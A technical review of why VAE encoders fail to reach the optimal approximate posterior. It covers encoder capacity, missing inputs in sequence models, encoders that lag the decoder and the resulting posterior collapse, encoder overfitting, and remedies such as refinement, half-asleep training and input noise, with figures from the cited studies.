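Capacity only matters if there is a suitable function to represent. As Margossian and Blei proved, one exists for VAEs and all other simple hierarchical models, so a network can close the gap there if it is large enough to represent that function. The formula for the best approximation shows why. Write θ for the parameters common to all observations. If q is factorised, its best factor for z_n is

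    q*(z_n) ∝ exp( E_q*(θ)[ log p(z_n|θ) + log p(x_n|z_n,θ) ] )

Only x_n differs between observations on the right-hand side. The rest of the dataset affects every z_n in the same way, through the distribution over θ. In Margossian and Blei's linear example, the best mean is proportional to x_n minus the average of the whole dataset. The encoder is not given that average as input, but it can learn it as part of its intercept. Margossian and Blei also prove that, apart from trivial cases with special symmetries, a function of x_n alone suffices only in simple hierarchical models.

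Time series usually fall outside this class. Margossian and Blei simulated 1,000 observations from a model in which each latent variable depends on the previous observation, so two equal observations need different approximations if their predecessors differ. An encoder given only x_n left a gap even with two hidden layers of 20 units, while one given both x_n and x_{n−1} closed it with layers of 4 units.

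In a hidden Markov model, each latent variable depends on the one before, so every observation in the series is informative about every latent variable. Suppose z₀ = 0, each later z_n equals the previous one plus standard Gaussian noise, and each x_n equals z_n plus standard Gaussian noise. If every observation in a long series happens to equal 1, the best means for the first three latent variables are 0.62, 0.85 and 0.94, and later ones approach 1. A function of x_n alone must return the same value for all of them, because its inputs are equal. A function that also takes the neighbouring observations must still return the same value throughout the middle of the series, where the neighbours are all 1 as well. Margossian and Blei's proof uses a similar series but leaves the starting point free. All the best means would then equal 1, so their example needs a fixed starting point.

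This result concerns whether the gap can be exactly zero, but the loss may be small when it cannot. In the example, an observation's weight in the best mean falls by a factor of 0.38 with each step of distance. An encoder that takes five observations on either side as input therefore misses less than 0.5% of the total weight. Margossian and Blei note that an encoder that takes the whole dataset as input can always close the gap.

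### Encoders that do not see all the data

If a dataset consists of many independent sequences, we can treat each whole sequence as a single observation. The model is then a simple hierarchical one again, and some function of the whole sequence has no amortization gap. Many sequence models, however, give their encoder only part of the sequence. For example, PlaNet (2019), which learns to predict video frames for planning, infers its current latent state from the current frame and the previous state. This is efficient and suits uses such as control, where future frames are not yet available. But the true posterior also depends on later frames, which often reveal what happened earlier.

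Bayer, Soelch and colleagues analyse the cost in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*. Let C be the part of the data that the encoder sees and C̄ the part it doesn't. All sequences with the same C must share one approximation. One might expect the best compromise to be the average of their posteriors, p(z|C), which is the correct answer for someone who knows only C. The ELBO has a different optimum:

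    ω(z) ∝ exp( E[ log p(z|C,C̄) ] ),   averaging over C̄ given C

Averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the distributions together, so a value of z gets low probability if any one posterior gives it very low probability. If half the possible futures imply a narrow posterior around −1 and the other half a narrow posterior around 1, the average of the posteriors has peaks at −1 and 1. The ELBO's optimum instead has a single narrow peak at 0, where neither posterior has much probability. Bayer and colleagues call the resulting loss the conditioning gap, and it remains even when the variational family and the network are unlimited.

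They illustrate it with a one-dimensional model, z ~ N(0, 1) and x ~ N(az, 0.1), where the second parameter is the variance and the data come from N(0, 1). The model fits the data perfectly when a² = 0.9, and the posterior then has mean 0.95x and variance 0.1. An encoder that receives no information about x must return the same distribution every time, and the best choice is N(0, 0.1). (The paper prints a smaller variance, which contradicts its own formula for the posterior.) The average divergence from the true posterior is 0.9/(2 × 0.1) = 4.5 nats, even though the variational family contains every posterior.

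The effect on the decoder is worse. With this encoder, the expected ELBO is −5.92 at the correct value of a and reaches its maximum of −4.77 at a = 0. Training would therefore produce a decoder that ignores the latent variable, even though this lowers the average log p(x) from −1.42 to −4.77.

Real encoders see at least some of the input, but the loss in ELBO from what they don't see can still be large. Bayer and colleagues presented each MNIST image as a sequence of rows, from top to bottom. The first few rows of a 3, an 8 and a 9 can look alike, so later rows are very informative. The model reached an ELBO of −98.99 when the encoder saw only the rows so far, and −88.45 when the encoder saw the whole image.

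They also generated 10,000 images from each model and labeled them with a classifier. Real digits are spread almost evenly over the ten classes, with a divergence from the uniform distribution of 0.002 nats. The divergence was 0.015 nats for images from the model with the fully informed encoder and 0.098 nats for images from the other model. The decoders had therefore learned different distributions, so the difference of 10.5 nats between the ELBOs combines worse inference with a worse model and does not equal the conditioning gap.

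Missing inputs do no harm if they carry no further information about z once C is known. This happens when the latent state evolves deterministically or when each observation fully reveals it. Bayer and colleagues suggest that such cases are overrepresented in earlier studies, several of which had found little benefit from giving the encoder all the inputs. A few extra inputs can also be enough to match the results of an encoder given the full series. On traffic speeds near Seattle, the test ELBO was −2.97 with an encoder that received only past measurements, −2.75 when it also received the first seven measurements while inferring the initial state, and −2.78 when it received the whole series.

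An encoder can also receive all the data and then discard some of it, as a latent neural process does when it takes a plain average. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* analyses models that average a feature computed from each example point, but the posterior's precision (the inverse of its variance) depends on the sum of the squared features. With unit noise, the precision is 3 for two points with features −1 and 1, and 1 for two points with features 0 and 0. Both pairs have an average of 0, so no network applied after the average can distinguish them, however large it is.

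### What capacity leaves unexplained

Missing inputs can't explain the gaps that Cremer and colleagues measured, because an image VAE's encoder receives the entire image. Limited capacity could, but tripling the number of weights removed only 17% of the gap on MNIST. At that rate, it would take about thirteen more triplings to bring the gap down to 0.1 nats. An extrapolation from a single comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that a simple shortage of units is an incomplete explanation.

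Margossian and Blei found that a much smaller encoder was enough, though by an easier standard. They fitted a similar model to 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, and an encoder with two hidden layers of 64 units reached the same ELBO as optimising each image separately. Cremer and colleagues found a gap of 4.22 nats on the same kind of images with 200 units. Margossian and Blei compared two complete training runs, each of which also had to fit the decoder, and they could not guarantee that either had converged. Their equal results mean that training with an encoder did no worse than training without one. Cremer and colleagues instead froze the decoder and optimised each image until it stopped improving.

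When a wider encoder reduces the gap, the narrower one may still have had enough capacity, since wider networks are often easier to train. In Margossian and Blei's experiment with a nonlinear model and 10,000 simulated observations, hidden layers of 4 units were enough to match separate optimisation, so a network of that size could represent the required function. But the outcome depended on the random seed, and some runs had not converged after 20,000 iterations. Training was fast and fairly stable with layers of 16 units, so the extra units helped the optimiser find a function that the smaller network could already represent.

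In Rohleff and Schropp's terms, the extra width reduced the optimization gap. Their convergence analysis bounds the remaining error by the square root of the sum of the two gaps, so it doesn't separate them either. Separating them for an image VAE would require knowing the best possible weights for an encoder of a given size.

In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues trained on only 1,000 MNIST images, and the inference gap almost disappeared, even with a factorised Gaussian. This result fits both readings, because an encoder has less to represent when there are fewer images, but it may also be easier to train on them. The model also overfitted badly, and *Amortized Inference Regularization* argues for deliberately restricting the encoder to reduce overfitting.

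Limited capacity convincingly explains the 43 nats lost by a linear encoder. It is a less convincing explanation for the 3.09 nats that remained on Fashion-MNIST with 500 units per layer, because no one has shown that this network could not represent a better function.

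## The view that the encoder is trained too slowly for a changing decoder

An encoder with enough capacity and complete inputs can still be inaccurate if the decoder keeps changing. The true posterior depends on the decoder's weights, so each decoder update changes the distribution the encoder has to match. In ordinary VAE training, the encoder takes one gradient step for every decoder step and may never catch up. The lag should be largest early in training, when the decoder changes quickly and the encoder's weights are still close to random.

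*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) argues that this delay also harms the decoder and can cause posterior collapse. Other researchers have found collapse in models where no encoder can lag. A fully collapsed model has almost no inference gap, so testing whether slow training widens the gap requires separate evidence.

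### How an uninformative encoder affects the decoder

Training on the ELBO raises log p(x) and also pulls the decoder's posterior towards q, the distribution the encoder currently returns. This pull vanishes when q equals the posterior, because the divergence between them is then at its minimum.

The one-dimensional model of Bayer and colleagues illustrates how strong the effect can be. In this model, z ~ N(0, 1), x ~ N(az, 0.1) and the data come from N(0, 1). Suppose that a = 0.1 and that the encoder still returns the prior for every x. Increasing a raises the average log p(x) by 7.4 nats per unit of a, but raises the divergence by 8.4. The ELBO therefore falls, and training moves a towards 0, where the decoder ignores z.

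Even an inaccurate encoder can prevent this. The true posterior mean is 0.91x, but the decoder's gradient changes sign once the encoder's mean exceeds about 0.1x, even if its variance is still 1. The problem arises when the encoder hardly responds to x.

He and colleagues use "inference collapse" for an encoder that returns the prior for every x, and "model collapse" for a decoder whose true posterior equals the prior. Posterior collapse means that both have occurred. They hypothesize that inference collapse early in training leads to lasting posterior collapse when the decoder is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each word or pixel from the ones before it. Such a decoder can model the data well without z. If it learns to do so while the encoder is still uninformative, there is little left to gain from using z later.

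### Tracking the encoder and the posterior during training

To test this, He and colleagues generated 20,000 sequences of ten symbols and trained a VAE with a single latent dimension on them. The encoder and decoder were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network for sequences. Because there was only one latent dimension, they could approximate the true posterior mean by summing over a grid from −20 to 20 in steps of 0.01. At four stages of training, they plotted this mean against the encoder's mean for 500 held-out sequences.

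The true posterior means and the encoder's means both started near zero for every sequence. The true means then spread out while the encoder's means stayed near zero, so the decoder had begun to use z but the encoder had not yet adapted. By the end of training, the true means had returned to zero too. The lag hypothesis predicts this order. If the decoder had never used z, the true means would have stayed at zero throughout.

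Their remedy was to update the encoder repeatedly on new batches before each decoder update until the ELBO stopped improving, which usually took 30 to 100 encoder updates. They returned to ordinary training once the mutual information between x and z under the encoder, a measure of how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about x, stopped rising on validation data, usually within five epochs (passes through the dataset). On the synthetic sequences, the encoder's means then followed the true ones, and the model did not collapse.

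He and colleagues also tested the method on Yahoo questions and answers, Yelp reviews and the handwritten characters of Omniglot. The table gives the estimated negative log-likelihood (lower is better) in nats per document or image, averaged over five runs. Annealing means starting with a low weight on the ELBO's KL penalty and raising it to 1, here over the first ten epochs.

| Model | Yahoo | Yelp | Omniglot |
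|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model without z | 328.0 | 358.1 | 89.73 |
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 358.3 | 89.41 |
| VAE with extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 356.9 | 89.05 |
| Ordinary VAE with annealing | 328.6 | 357.9 | 89.21 |
| Extra encoder updates and annealing | 326.7 | 355.9 | 89.11 |

The ordinary VAE collapsed completely on both text datasets. With the extra updates, the divergence of q from the prior was 5.6 nats on Yahoo and 3.4 on Yelp, so the latent variables carried some information. The likelihood gains were small but mostly larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 nats on text. On Yahoo, the extra updates beat the model without latent variables only when combined with annealing.

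Training took 2.2 to 3.7 times as long as for an ordinary VAE. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the diagnosis but objects to the extra training time. It proposes batch normalisation in the encoder instead, which avoids collapse and is almost as fast as ordinary training.

Two further experiments by He and colleagues complicate this interpretation. In the first, they raised the encoder's learning rate on Yelp instead of giving it more updates. The model still collapsed at rates up to six times the decoder's, and training became unstable at eight times or more. Larger encoder steps evidently cannot replace many updates against a fixed decoder.

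In the second, they kept ordinary updates but annealed the KL penalty much more slowly, over the first 100,000 iterations. This also prevented collapse, with negative log-likelihoods of 327.5 on Yahoo and 356.8 on Yelp, at least as good as those from extra encoder updates without annealing. A low KL penalty may give the encoder time to catch up, or it may prevent collapse for reasons unrelated to lag. The success of the extra updates therefore shows that training the encoder faster is one way to avoid collapse in these models, but not that lag is the only cause.

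### Refining the encoder's output for each datapoint

Another approach protects the decoder from a poor encoder by improving q separately for each datapoint during training. Write λ for the means and variances that define q, and θ for the decoder's weights. The common algorithm is

    1. Start from the encoder's output:   λ_0 = encoder(x)
    2. Take K gradient steps for this x:  λ_{k+1} = λ_k + α ∇_λ L(x; θ, λ_k)
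    3. Update the decoder's weights θ to raise L(x; θ, λ_K)
    4. Update the encoder's weights

Here L is the ELBO and α is the step size. The decoder learns from λ_K, which is closer to the optimum for that datapoint than λ_0. Each gradient step requires a forward and a backward pass through the decoder, so the computation grows with K.

In *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017) developed their version for word counts and movie ratings. Most words are rare in such data, so an encoder needs many passes through the dataset to learn what they imply about z. Meanwhile, the decoder receives what they describe as essentially random learning signals. They refined the encoder's output for 100 steps per document, but updated the encoder on the ordinary ELBO using its unrefined output.

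They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per word, on RCV1, a collection of about 800,000 news stories. An ordinary VAE with a three-layer decoder reached 396, or 355 if they refined the encoder's output at test time only. Refining it during training as well lowered perplexity to 331. The drop from 396 to 355 comes from better inference with the same decoder, and the further drop to 331 comes from a better decoder. On a dataset of movie ratings, refinement increased training time from 8 hours to 1.5 days.

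In *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018) changed step 4 of Krishnan and colleagues' method so that the encoder learns to produce good starting points for refinement. They differentiate through all K refinement steps and update the encoder to raise the ELBO at λ_K. This requires second derivatives of the ELBO, which they approximate by comparing gradients at two nearby points.

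On Yahoo, with annealing and 20 steps, the negative ELBO was 327.5 nats, compared with 330.2 for an ordinary VAE and 329.1 for a language model without z. Their implementation of Krishnan and colleagues' method also avoided collapse, but its negative ELBO of 330.5 was no better than the ordinary VAE's.

Refining an ordinary VAE at test time did not reproduce this result. Forty steps from a random start reduced its perplexity only from 62.7 to 62.3, while the semi-amortized model reached 60.4, so the benefit came mostly from training a different decoder. He and colleagues found that ten refinement steps made training about 10 times slower than for an ordinary VAE on text and 15 times slower on Omniglot. With annealing, the semi-amortized model gave likelihoods similar to those from He and colleagues' method of extra encoder updates, which took less time to train.

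*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) replaced the fixed update rule of step 2 with a neural network that takes the current λ and the ELBO's gradient and returns a new λ. The network can learn how far to move in each situation, whereas ordinary gradient ascent needs a hand-chosen step size. On MNIST, it reached a higher ELBO in fewer steps than conventional optimisers, and it remained stable for hundreds of steps although it was trained with only 16.

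The gain in likelihood over an ordinary encoder was small on MNIST, where the negative log-likelihood fell from 84.14 to 83.84 nats, and much larger on RCV1, where perplexity fell from 323 to 285. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that refinement takes extra computation, since a 16-step refiner evaluates the ELBO and its gradient 16 times per datapoint. A later paper with the same main title as theirs, *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025), extends learned refinement to in-context learning and learned optimisers.

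The earlier methods discard the intermediate distributions that refinement produces before λ_K. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019) keep them in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*. They draw one sample at each step, compute its importance weight w_k = p(x,z_k)/q(z_k; λ_k), and train the decoder on the logarithm of a weighted average of all the weights. They prove that this objective is still a lower bound on log p(x), even though each step depends on the samples before it.

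On Omniglot, the test log-likelihood rose from −89.65 nats with ordinary refinement to −88.80 with this method. The method needs almost no more computation than ordinary refinement if the decoder update uses a single sample, drawn from the stored samples with probability proportional to its weight.

Some of this gain comes from averaging several importance weights rather than from refinement. Training on the importance-weighted bound of Burda and colleagues, with ten samples from an unrefined encoder, gave −89.02 on Omniglot and beat ordinary refinement on Fashion-MNIST. Refinement mattered much more on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. There, ordinary refinement reached −2,074 nats, compared with −2,149 for the importance-weighted bound and −2,203 for an ordinary VAE.

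### Collapse without a lagging encoder

The strongest objections to lag as a general explanation of collapse come from models with exact or unrestricted inference. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied a linear decoder with Gaussian noise:

    x ~ N(Wz + μ, σ²I)

In this model, known as probabilistic PCA, log p(x) and the posterior have closed forms. Even when trained on the exact likelihood, without an encoder, the model can still collapse. If the noise variance σ² is fixed and the data's variance in some direction is smaller than σ², the model treats variation in that direction as noise, and a latent dimension that has no effect on x is stable. If training also adjusts σ², these collapsed solutions are no longer local maxima. Lucas and colleagues also prove that training a linear VAE on the ELBO instead of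 the exact likelihood adds no local maxima.

The one-dimensional example can show what role the encoder's speed has in such a model. Let the noise variance be v instead of 0.1, let the encoder's mean be kx, and let r be the encoder's learning rate relative to the decoder's. Close to collapse, where a and k are both near zero, following the gradients of the ELBO gives

    da/dt = (k − a)/v
    dk/dt = r(a/v − k)

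If v is below the data variance of 1, one combination of a and k grows for every positive r, so even a very slow encoder eventually escapes collapse. If v is above 1, both a and k shrink to zero however fast the encoder learns. The noise level therefore determines whether collapse is stable, and the encoder's speed affects only how long the escape takes.

Lucas and colleagues found a similar effect of noise in deep VAEs. They trained models with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST and counted a dimension as collapsed if its divergence from the prior was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. About 90% of the dimensions collapsed with σ² fixed at 10, compared with 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.1.

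When they let training adjust σ², its starting value still mattered. With a starting value of 10, 74% of the dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% for 0.001, although the final noise levels were similar (1.32 and 1.21). The linear theory does not predict this difference. Early training evidently matters in deep models, which is compatible with He and colleagues' account but does not show that the encoder is the cause.

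Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, attribute much collapse to poor local minima of deep autoencoders. They first analyze a model whose decoder is almost linear but returns zero when its input is smaller than some threshold. Each datapoint has its own freely adjustable mean and variance instead of a shared encoder. They prove that for some datasets, this model can reconstruct the data perfectly but also has a collapsed solution that no small change can improve. If the decoder's weights are near zero, almost every z falls below the threshold, and a slightly larger weight barely changes the reconstruction. Extra encoder updates could not help there, because the means and variances are already at a local optimum.

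For their second argument, Dai and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders, with no KL penalty, on Fashion-MNIST using between one and ten hidden layers. The reconstruction error on training data fell with depth and then rose. A deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can, so the rise must come from failed optimisation. A VAE that reconstructs badly has a large optimal noise variance, and they prove that above some finite variance the collapsed solution has a better ELBO. On photographs of faces, deeper VAEs did have more latent dimensions close to the prior.

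These results refute the claim that collapse always requires a lagging encoder, but they mostly do not contradict He and colleagues' own experiments. A text decoder outputs word probabilities and has no noise variance to set too high. Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude powerful autoregressive decoders, and they present poor local minima as an additional risk, not a replacement for existing explanations. Lag remains a plausible cause of collapse in autoregressive text models, but in VAEs with Gaussian noise, the noise level and network depth are better-supported causes.

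### Whether slow training widens the gap

Preventing collapse can make the final inference gap larger. In He and colleagues' experiments on Yahoo, the estimated log p(x) exceeded the ELBO by 0.1 nats for the collapsed VAE and by 1.6 nats for the model with extra encoder updates. On Yelp the differences were 0.2 and 1.0 nats. The models with extra updates had informative posteriors, unlike the collapsed ones, and the encoder could match these only approximately. A small final gap is therefore not evidence that the encoder kept up with the decoder during training.

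Refinement likewise improves the decoder without necessarily closing the encoder's gap. Krishnan and colleagues' perplexities imply an amortization gap of about 0.11 nats per word for the ordinary VAE (396 and 355) and about 0.13 for the model trained with refinement (378 and 331). Refinement at test time still helps the second model because its encoder is no closer to the optimum than the ordinary VAE's.

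The best evidence that lag matters early in training comes from Krishnan and colleagues. They trained one model on Wikipedia articles with refinement for ten epochs and without it for the next ten, and another in the reverse order. Most of the benefit came from early refinement, and the model refined late did not catch up. But switching refinement on after ten epochs also produced a sharp improvement, so the encoder's output was still poor by then. A deeper encoder did not solve the problem, which suggests that limited capacity was not the only cause.

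Throughout training, Shu and colleagues tracked how much nine refinement steps improved the bound. On Omniglot, the improvement was negligible after the first 5,000 iterations, during which they annealed the KL penalty. On SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, it kept growing. If lag were a problem only in the first few epochs, the improvement should have shrunk as the decoder settled. One possible reason for the growth is that a better decoder has more complicated posteriors, which would be hard to match even if the decoder stopped changing.

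A gap can also arise when the decoder does not change. Kim and colleagues generated short sequences from a known random decoder, kept the decoder fixed and trained only the inference side. The negative ELBO was 21.77 nats with an ordinary encoder and 20.13 with their semi-amortized method, while the estimated true value was 19.63. Both methods used factorised Gaussians, so the ordinary encoder had an amortization gap of at least 1.64 nats. This gap could have come from limited capacity, incomplete optimisation or overfitting to the 5,000 training sequences, but not from a changing decoder.

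One could measure how much lag contributes to a trained VAE's amortization gap by freezing the decoder and training the encoder further on the same data. Any reduction in the gap would be due to the encoder not having caught up with the decoder, and whatever remained would need another explanation.

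## The view that the encoder overfits its training data

Training an encoder for longer with the decoder frozen can shrink the amortization gap on the training images but widen it on all others. The encoder then outputs nearly optimal means and variances for the training images, but the mapping it has learned does not generalize to new ones.

Overfitting cannot explain a gap on the training images themselves, which is what Cremer and colleagues' tables report. It can explain an additional loss on unseen images. The amortization gap of an unseen image is still L[q*] − L[q], with q* optimised for that image, so on average

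    gap on unseen images = gap on training images + increase from training to unseen images

A weak encoder mainly enlarges the first term on the right, and an overfitted encoder enlarges the second.

Wu and colleagues had already attributed poor importance-sampling estimates of log p(x) to encoders that had overfitted their training data.

### Training and validation curves

Cremer and colleagues tracked both gaps during training on 50,000 binarised Fashion-MNIST images. Their standard model had 20 latent dimensions, and its encoder and decoder each had two hidden layers of 200 units. A second model added a flow. A third had a larger decoder and a fourth had a larger encoder, with three hidden layers of 500 units in the enlarged network.

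In all four models, the approximation gap was about the same on training and validation images. Each model's approximating distribution, either a Gaussian or a flow, could therefore match the posteriors of validation images about as well as those of training images. The amortization gap was larger on the validation images, and the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model.

The larger encoder had a particularly large inference gap on validation images. By the end of training, its model and the flow model had similar log p(x) on these images, but the ELBO was much lower with the larger encoder. Cremer and colleagues conclude that a flow may be the better way to add capacity when inference on new images has to be fast. They computed these values on samples of only 100 images, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

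### Splitting overfitting between decoder and encoder

Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, asked which part of a VAE is responsible when its test ELBO gets worse during training. They start from a decomposition of the average ELBO over the data distribution:

    average ELBO = −H(p_data) − KL(p_data(x) || p(x)) − average KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x))

The first term is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The second depends only on the decoder and the prior, while the third also depends on the encoder. Training estimates both from a finite set of images, so either network can overfit.

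To separate the encoder's overfitting from the decoder's, Zhang and colleagues trained a VAE on binarised MNIST for 1,000 epochs. The ELBO kept improving on training images while it deteriorated on test images. They then froze the decoder from various stages of training and trained the encoder on the test images. With these refitted encoders, the test ELBO got only slightly worse over the 1,000 epochs, so most of the deterioration came from the encoder. They also found that the encoder overfitted with 16, 64 and 128 latent dimensions.

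Training on test images is legitimate here because the decoder is not trained on them and the refitted encoder serves only to estimate q*. If the refitted encoder is worse than q*, the original encoder's true share of the loss is larger than measured.

Zhang and colleagues' "amortized inference generalization gap" is L[q*] − L[q] averaged over the data distribution, which is the amortization gap on unseen images. They describe it as fundamentally different from Cremer and colleagues' amortization gap, which also exists on training images, but the two differ only because Zhang and colleagues assume that a powerful encoder reaches q* on every training image. Cremer and colleagues' measurements show that this assumption often fails, so part of the gap on test images may not come from overfitting. The growth of the gap during training is better evidence of overfitting, since the training ELBO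 was improving at the same time.

### Training the encoder on samples from the model

An encoder that overfits needs more data, which the decoder can generate. Drawing z from the prior and then x from p(x|z) gives a new image every time. The wake-sleep algorithm, which Hinton and others developed for the Helmholtz machine in 1995, trained its recognition network on such samples in the "sleep" phase. But sleep training minimised KL(p || q), whereas the ELBO contains KL(q || p), so it does not necessarily raise the ELBO.

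Zhang and colleagues keep the ELBO's direction of the divergence and mix the two kinds of image:

    minimise over encoders:  E_{x~m} [ KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x)) ]
    where  m(x) = α p(x) + (1 − α) p_train(x)

Here p(x) is the model's own distribution and p_train is the training set. Ordinary training corresponds to α = 0, while the "reverse half-asleep" method sets α to 0.5. The decoder stays fixed, so minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the ELBO on the mixture.

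If the model matched the data distribution perfectly, α = 1 would be equivalent to an unlimited training set. Zhang and colleagues created this case by using a trained VAE as the source of the data. They drew 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images from it and trained new encoders for the same decoder. Training on model samples with the ELBO's divergence gave the best test result, followed by the original sleep phase and then ordinary training.

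Real models are imperfect, and on real MNIST images the mixture did better than model samples alone. On CIFAR-10, decoding z drawn from the prior can produce blurry or invalid images, so Zhang and colleagues picked a training image, drew z from the encoder's distribution for that image, and decoded it.

The table compares three ways of training the encoder, with the same fixed decoder in each row. Test results are in bits per dimension, the negative ELBO in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of pixel values (lower is better). The noise method, from *Amortized Inference Regularization*, perturbs the encoder's input.

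| Dataset | Ordinary training | Input noise, best level | Half-asleep | Gain of half-asleep over ordinary, nats per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binarised MNIST | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.187 | 7 |
| Grey-level MNIST | 1.543 | 1.515 | 1.513 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.592 | 4.591 | 4.572 | 43 |

Each row uses the same decoder and variational family throughout, so log p(x) and the approximation gap are also the same within a row. The whole gain therefore comes from a smaller amortization gap, which means that the ordinary encoder's amortization gap was at least about 7 nats on binarised MNIST test images. Noise gave nearly the same result on grey-level MNIST but almost no gain on CIFAR-10.

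The MNIST models had trained for 1,000 epochs, which gives an encoder plenty of time to overfit. In a separate compression experiment, with 100 epochs and a smaller latent space, the half-asleep method gained only about 3 nats on binarised MNIST. Stopping training earlier probably prevents some of the overfitting.

The best time to start the method depends on the dataset. In the experiments above, Zhang and colleagues applied it only after ordinary training had finished. On binarised MNIST, starting at the first epoch gave a better test ELBO than either ordinary training or starting after it. On grey-level MNIST, starting at the first epoch did worse than ordinary training. Starting after 200 epochs beat ordinary training but did not beat starting after training had finished. They suspect that on more complex data an untrained decoder generates invalid images, which mislead the encoder.

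### What the encoder's errors cost in compression

In lossless compression with a VAE, the average file size is the negative ELBO in bits, so every nat of amortization gap adds 1.44 bits per image. The method behind this is called bits-back coding. It starts with a message that already contains some random bits:

    1. Decode some of these bits into a value of z, using q(z|x):   removes −log₂ q(z|x) bits
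    2. Encode the image x, using p(x|z):                             adds −log₂ p(x|z) bits
    3. Encode z, using the prior p(z):                               adds −log₂ p(z) bits

The receiver reverses the steps and recovers both the image and the original random bits. If q is far from the posterior, the bits removed in step 1 do not make up for the extra bits in steps 2 and 3.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the half-asleep encoder reduced the compressed size from 0.185 to 0.179 bits per dimension on binarised MNIST, and from 4.602 to 4.585 on CIFAR-10. This saves about 5 of 145 bits per MNIST image (3%) and 52 of 14,137 bits per CIFAR-10 image (0.4%). The savings are small, but compression takes no longer, because only the encoder's weights have changed.

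Optimising q separately for each image is the slower alternative. The receiver can repeat the same optimisation, since it recovers x before it needs q(z|x). Matching the half-asleep encoder this way took seven gradient steps per image from the original encoder on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10, which increased compression time by 117% and 46% respectively. For the same number of steps, starting from the half-asleep encoder gave smaller files than starting from the original.

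### Restricting the encoder on purpose

Shu, Bui and three co-authors proposed a different remedy in *Amortized Inference Regularization*. They rewrite VAE training as

    maximise over decoders:  average log p(x) − min over f in F of average KL(f(x) || p(z|x))

where F is the set of functions the encoder can represent. The second term penalises decoders whose posteriors no encoder in F can match. A smaller F makes this penalty larger. Most work on inference treats the penalty as a defect to reduce, while they use it to keep both networks from overfitting.

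The first method adds Gaussian noise to the encoder's input. The encoder receives x + ε but has to match the posterior of the clean image x, so it must give similar outputs for similar inputs. A milder version averages the noisy and noise-free objectives with equal weight. The second method caps the length of the weight vector that feeds each unit, which limits how quickly the encoder's output can change with the input.

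For an encoder of unlimited capacity, noise provably makes the best output a weighted average of the training images' posterior parameters, with closer images getting more weight. Suppose there are only two training images, with posteriors N(−1, 0.1) and N(1, 0.1), where the second number is the variance. If the images are four noise standard deviations apart, the best output for the first image has a mean of almost exactly −1. If they are one standard deviation apart, the mean is −0.24.

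This theorem probably does not explain the gains on real images. The best noise level for the milder version on MNIST was about 0.18 per pixel. Two binary images that differ in 25 pixels are 5 units apart, or about 28 times the noise level, so an encoder of unlimited capacity could tell them apart almost perfectly despite the noise. The benefit more likely comes from how noise constrains a network of limited size, which the theorem does not cover.

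### Why a smoother encoder also regularises the decoder

The decoder learns from the values of z that the encoder supplies. *Amortized Inference Regularization* shows that, for a fixed encoder, the best unrestricted decoder returns a weighted average of the training images:

    g(z) = Σ_i w_i(z) x_i,   with w_i(z) = q(z|x_i) / Σ_j q(z|x_j)

An image gets a high weight at z if the encoder is likely to map it there. A smoother encoder produces distributions that overlap more across images, so the decoder averages over the images more evenly.

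In the two-image example, some pixels are 1 in the first image and 0 in the second. At z = −0.5, the decoder gives such a pixel a 0.99995 probability of being 1 if the encoder's means are −1 and 1, and a 0.92 probability if they are −0.24 and 0.24. If the pixel is 0 in a new image, the decoder with the widely spaced means loses 10 nats on it and the smoother decoder loses 2.5. If the pixel is 1, the smoother decoder loses 0.08 nats. Smoothing thus makes the decoder less overconfident, but too much makes every output resemble the average training image.

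Both networks improved in the paper's test results. All figures are in nats, and lower is better. "Mild noise" is the version that averages the two objectives.

| Dataset (training images) | Encoder | −log p(x) | Inference gap | −ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (50,000) | Ordinary | 86.93 | 8.54 | 95.48 |
| | Mild noise | 86.46 | 6.34 | 92.80 |
| | Full noise | 86.51 | 6.83 | 93.35 |
| | Limited weights | 86.42 | 6.68 | 93.10 |
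| Omniglot (23,000) | Ordinary | 110.32 | 12.03 | 122.35 |
| | Mild noise | 109.31 | 12.56 | 121.87 |
| | Full noise | 110.12 | 12.44 | 122.56 |
| Caltech silhouettes (4,100) | Ordinary | 109.14 | 28.90 | 138.05 |
| | Mild noise | 108.64 | 23.40 | 132.04 |
| | Full noise | 108.66 | 23.94 | 132.60 |

Mild noise improved log p(x) by 0.5 to 1.0 nats on every dataset. It reduced the inference gap by 2.2 nats on MNIST and 5.5 on the silhouettes, which had by far the fewest training images. On Omniglot the gap grew slightly, so the ELBO improved only because log p(x) increased.

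The likelihood estimates do not depend much on the overfitted encoders, because Shu et al. refined q for each test image with 3,000 gradient steps before drawing 5,000 importance samples from it. Even 100,000 samples from the encoder's unrefined q gave a worse estimate.

The gains also persisted in training on the importance-weighted bound with 64 samples, with mild noise improving log p(x) by 0.5 nats on MNIST, 1.3 on Omniglot and 1.9 on the silhouettes. Importance weighting makes the effective approximation more flexible, so the same restriction on the encoder has less effect. In the experiments, it also made excessive noise less harmful.

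These experiments retrained the decoder each time, so the inference gap may have shrunk partly because the posteriors were easier to match. That cannot be the only explanation, because when Zhang and colleagues kept the decoder fixed, noise still reduced the amortization gap by about 5 nats on binarised MNIST test images.

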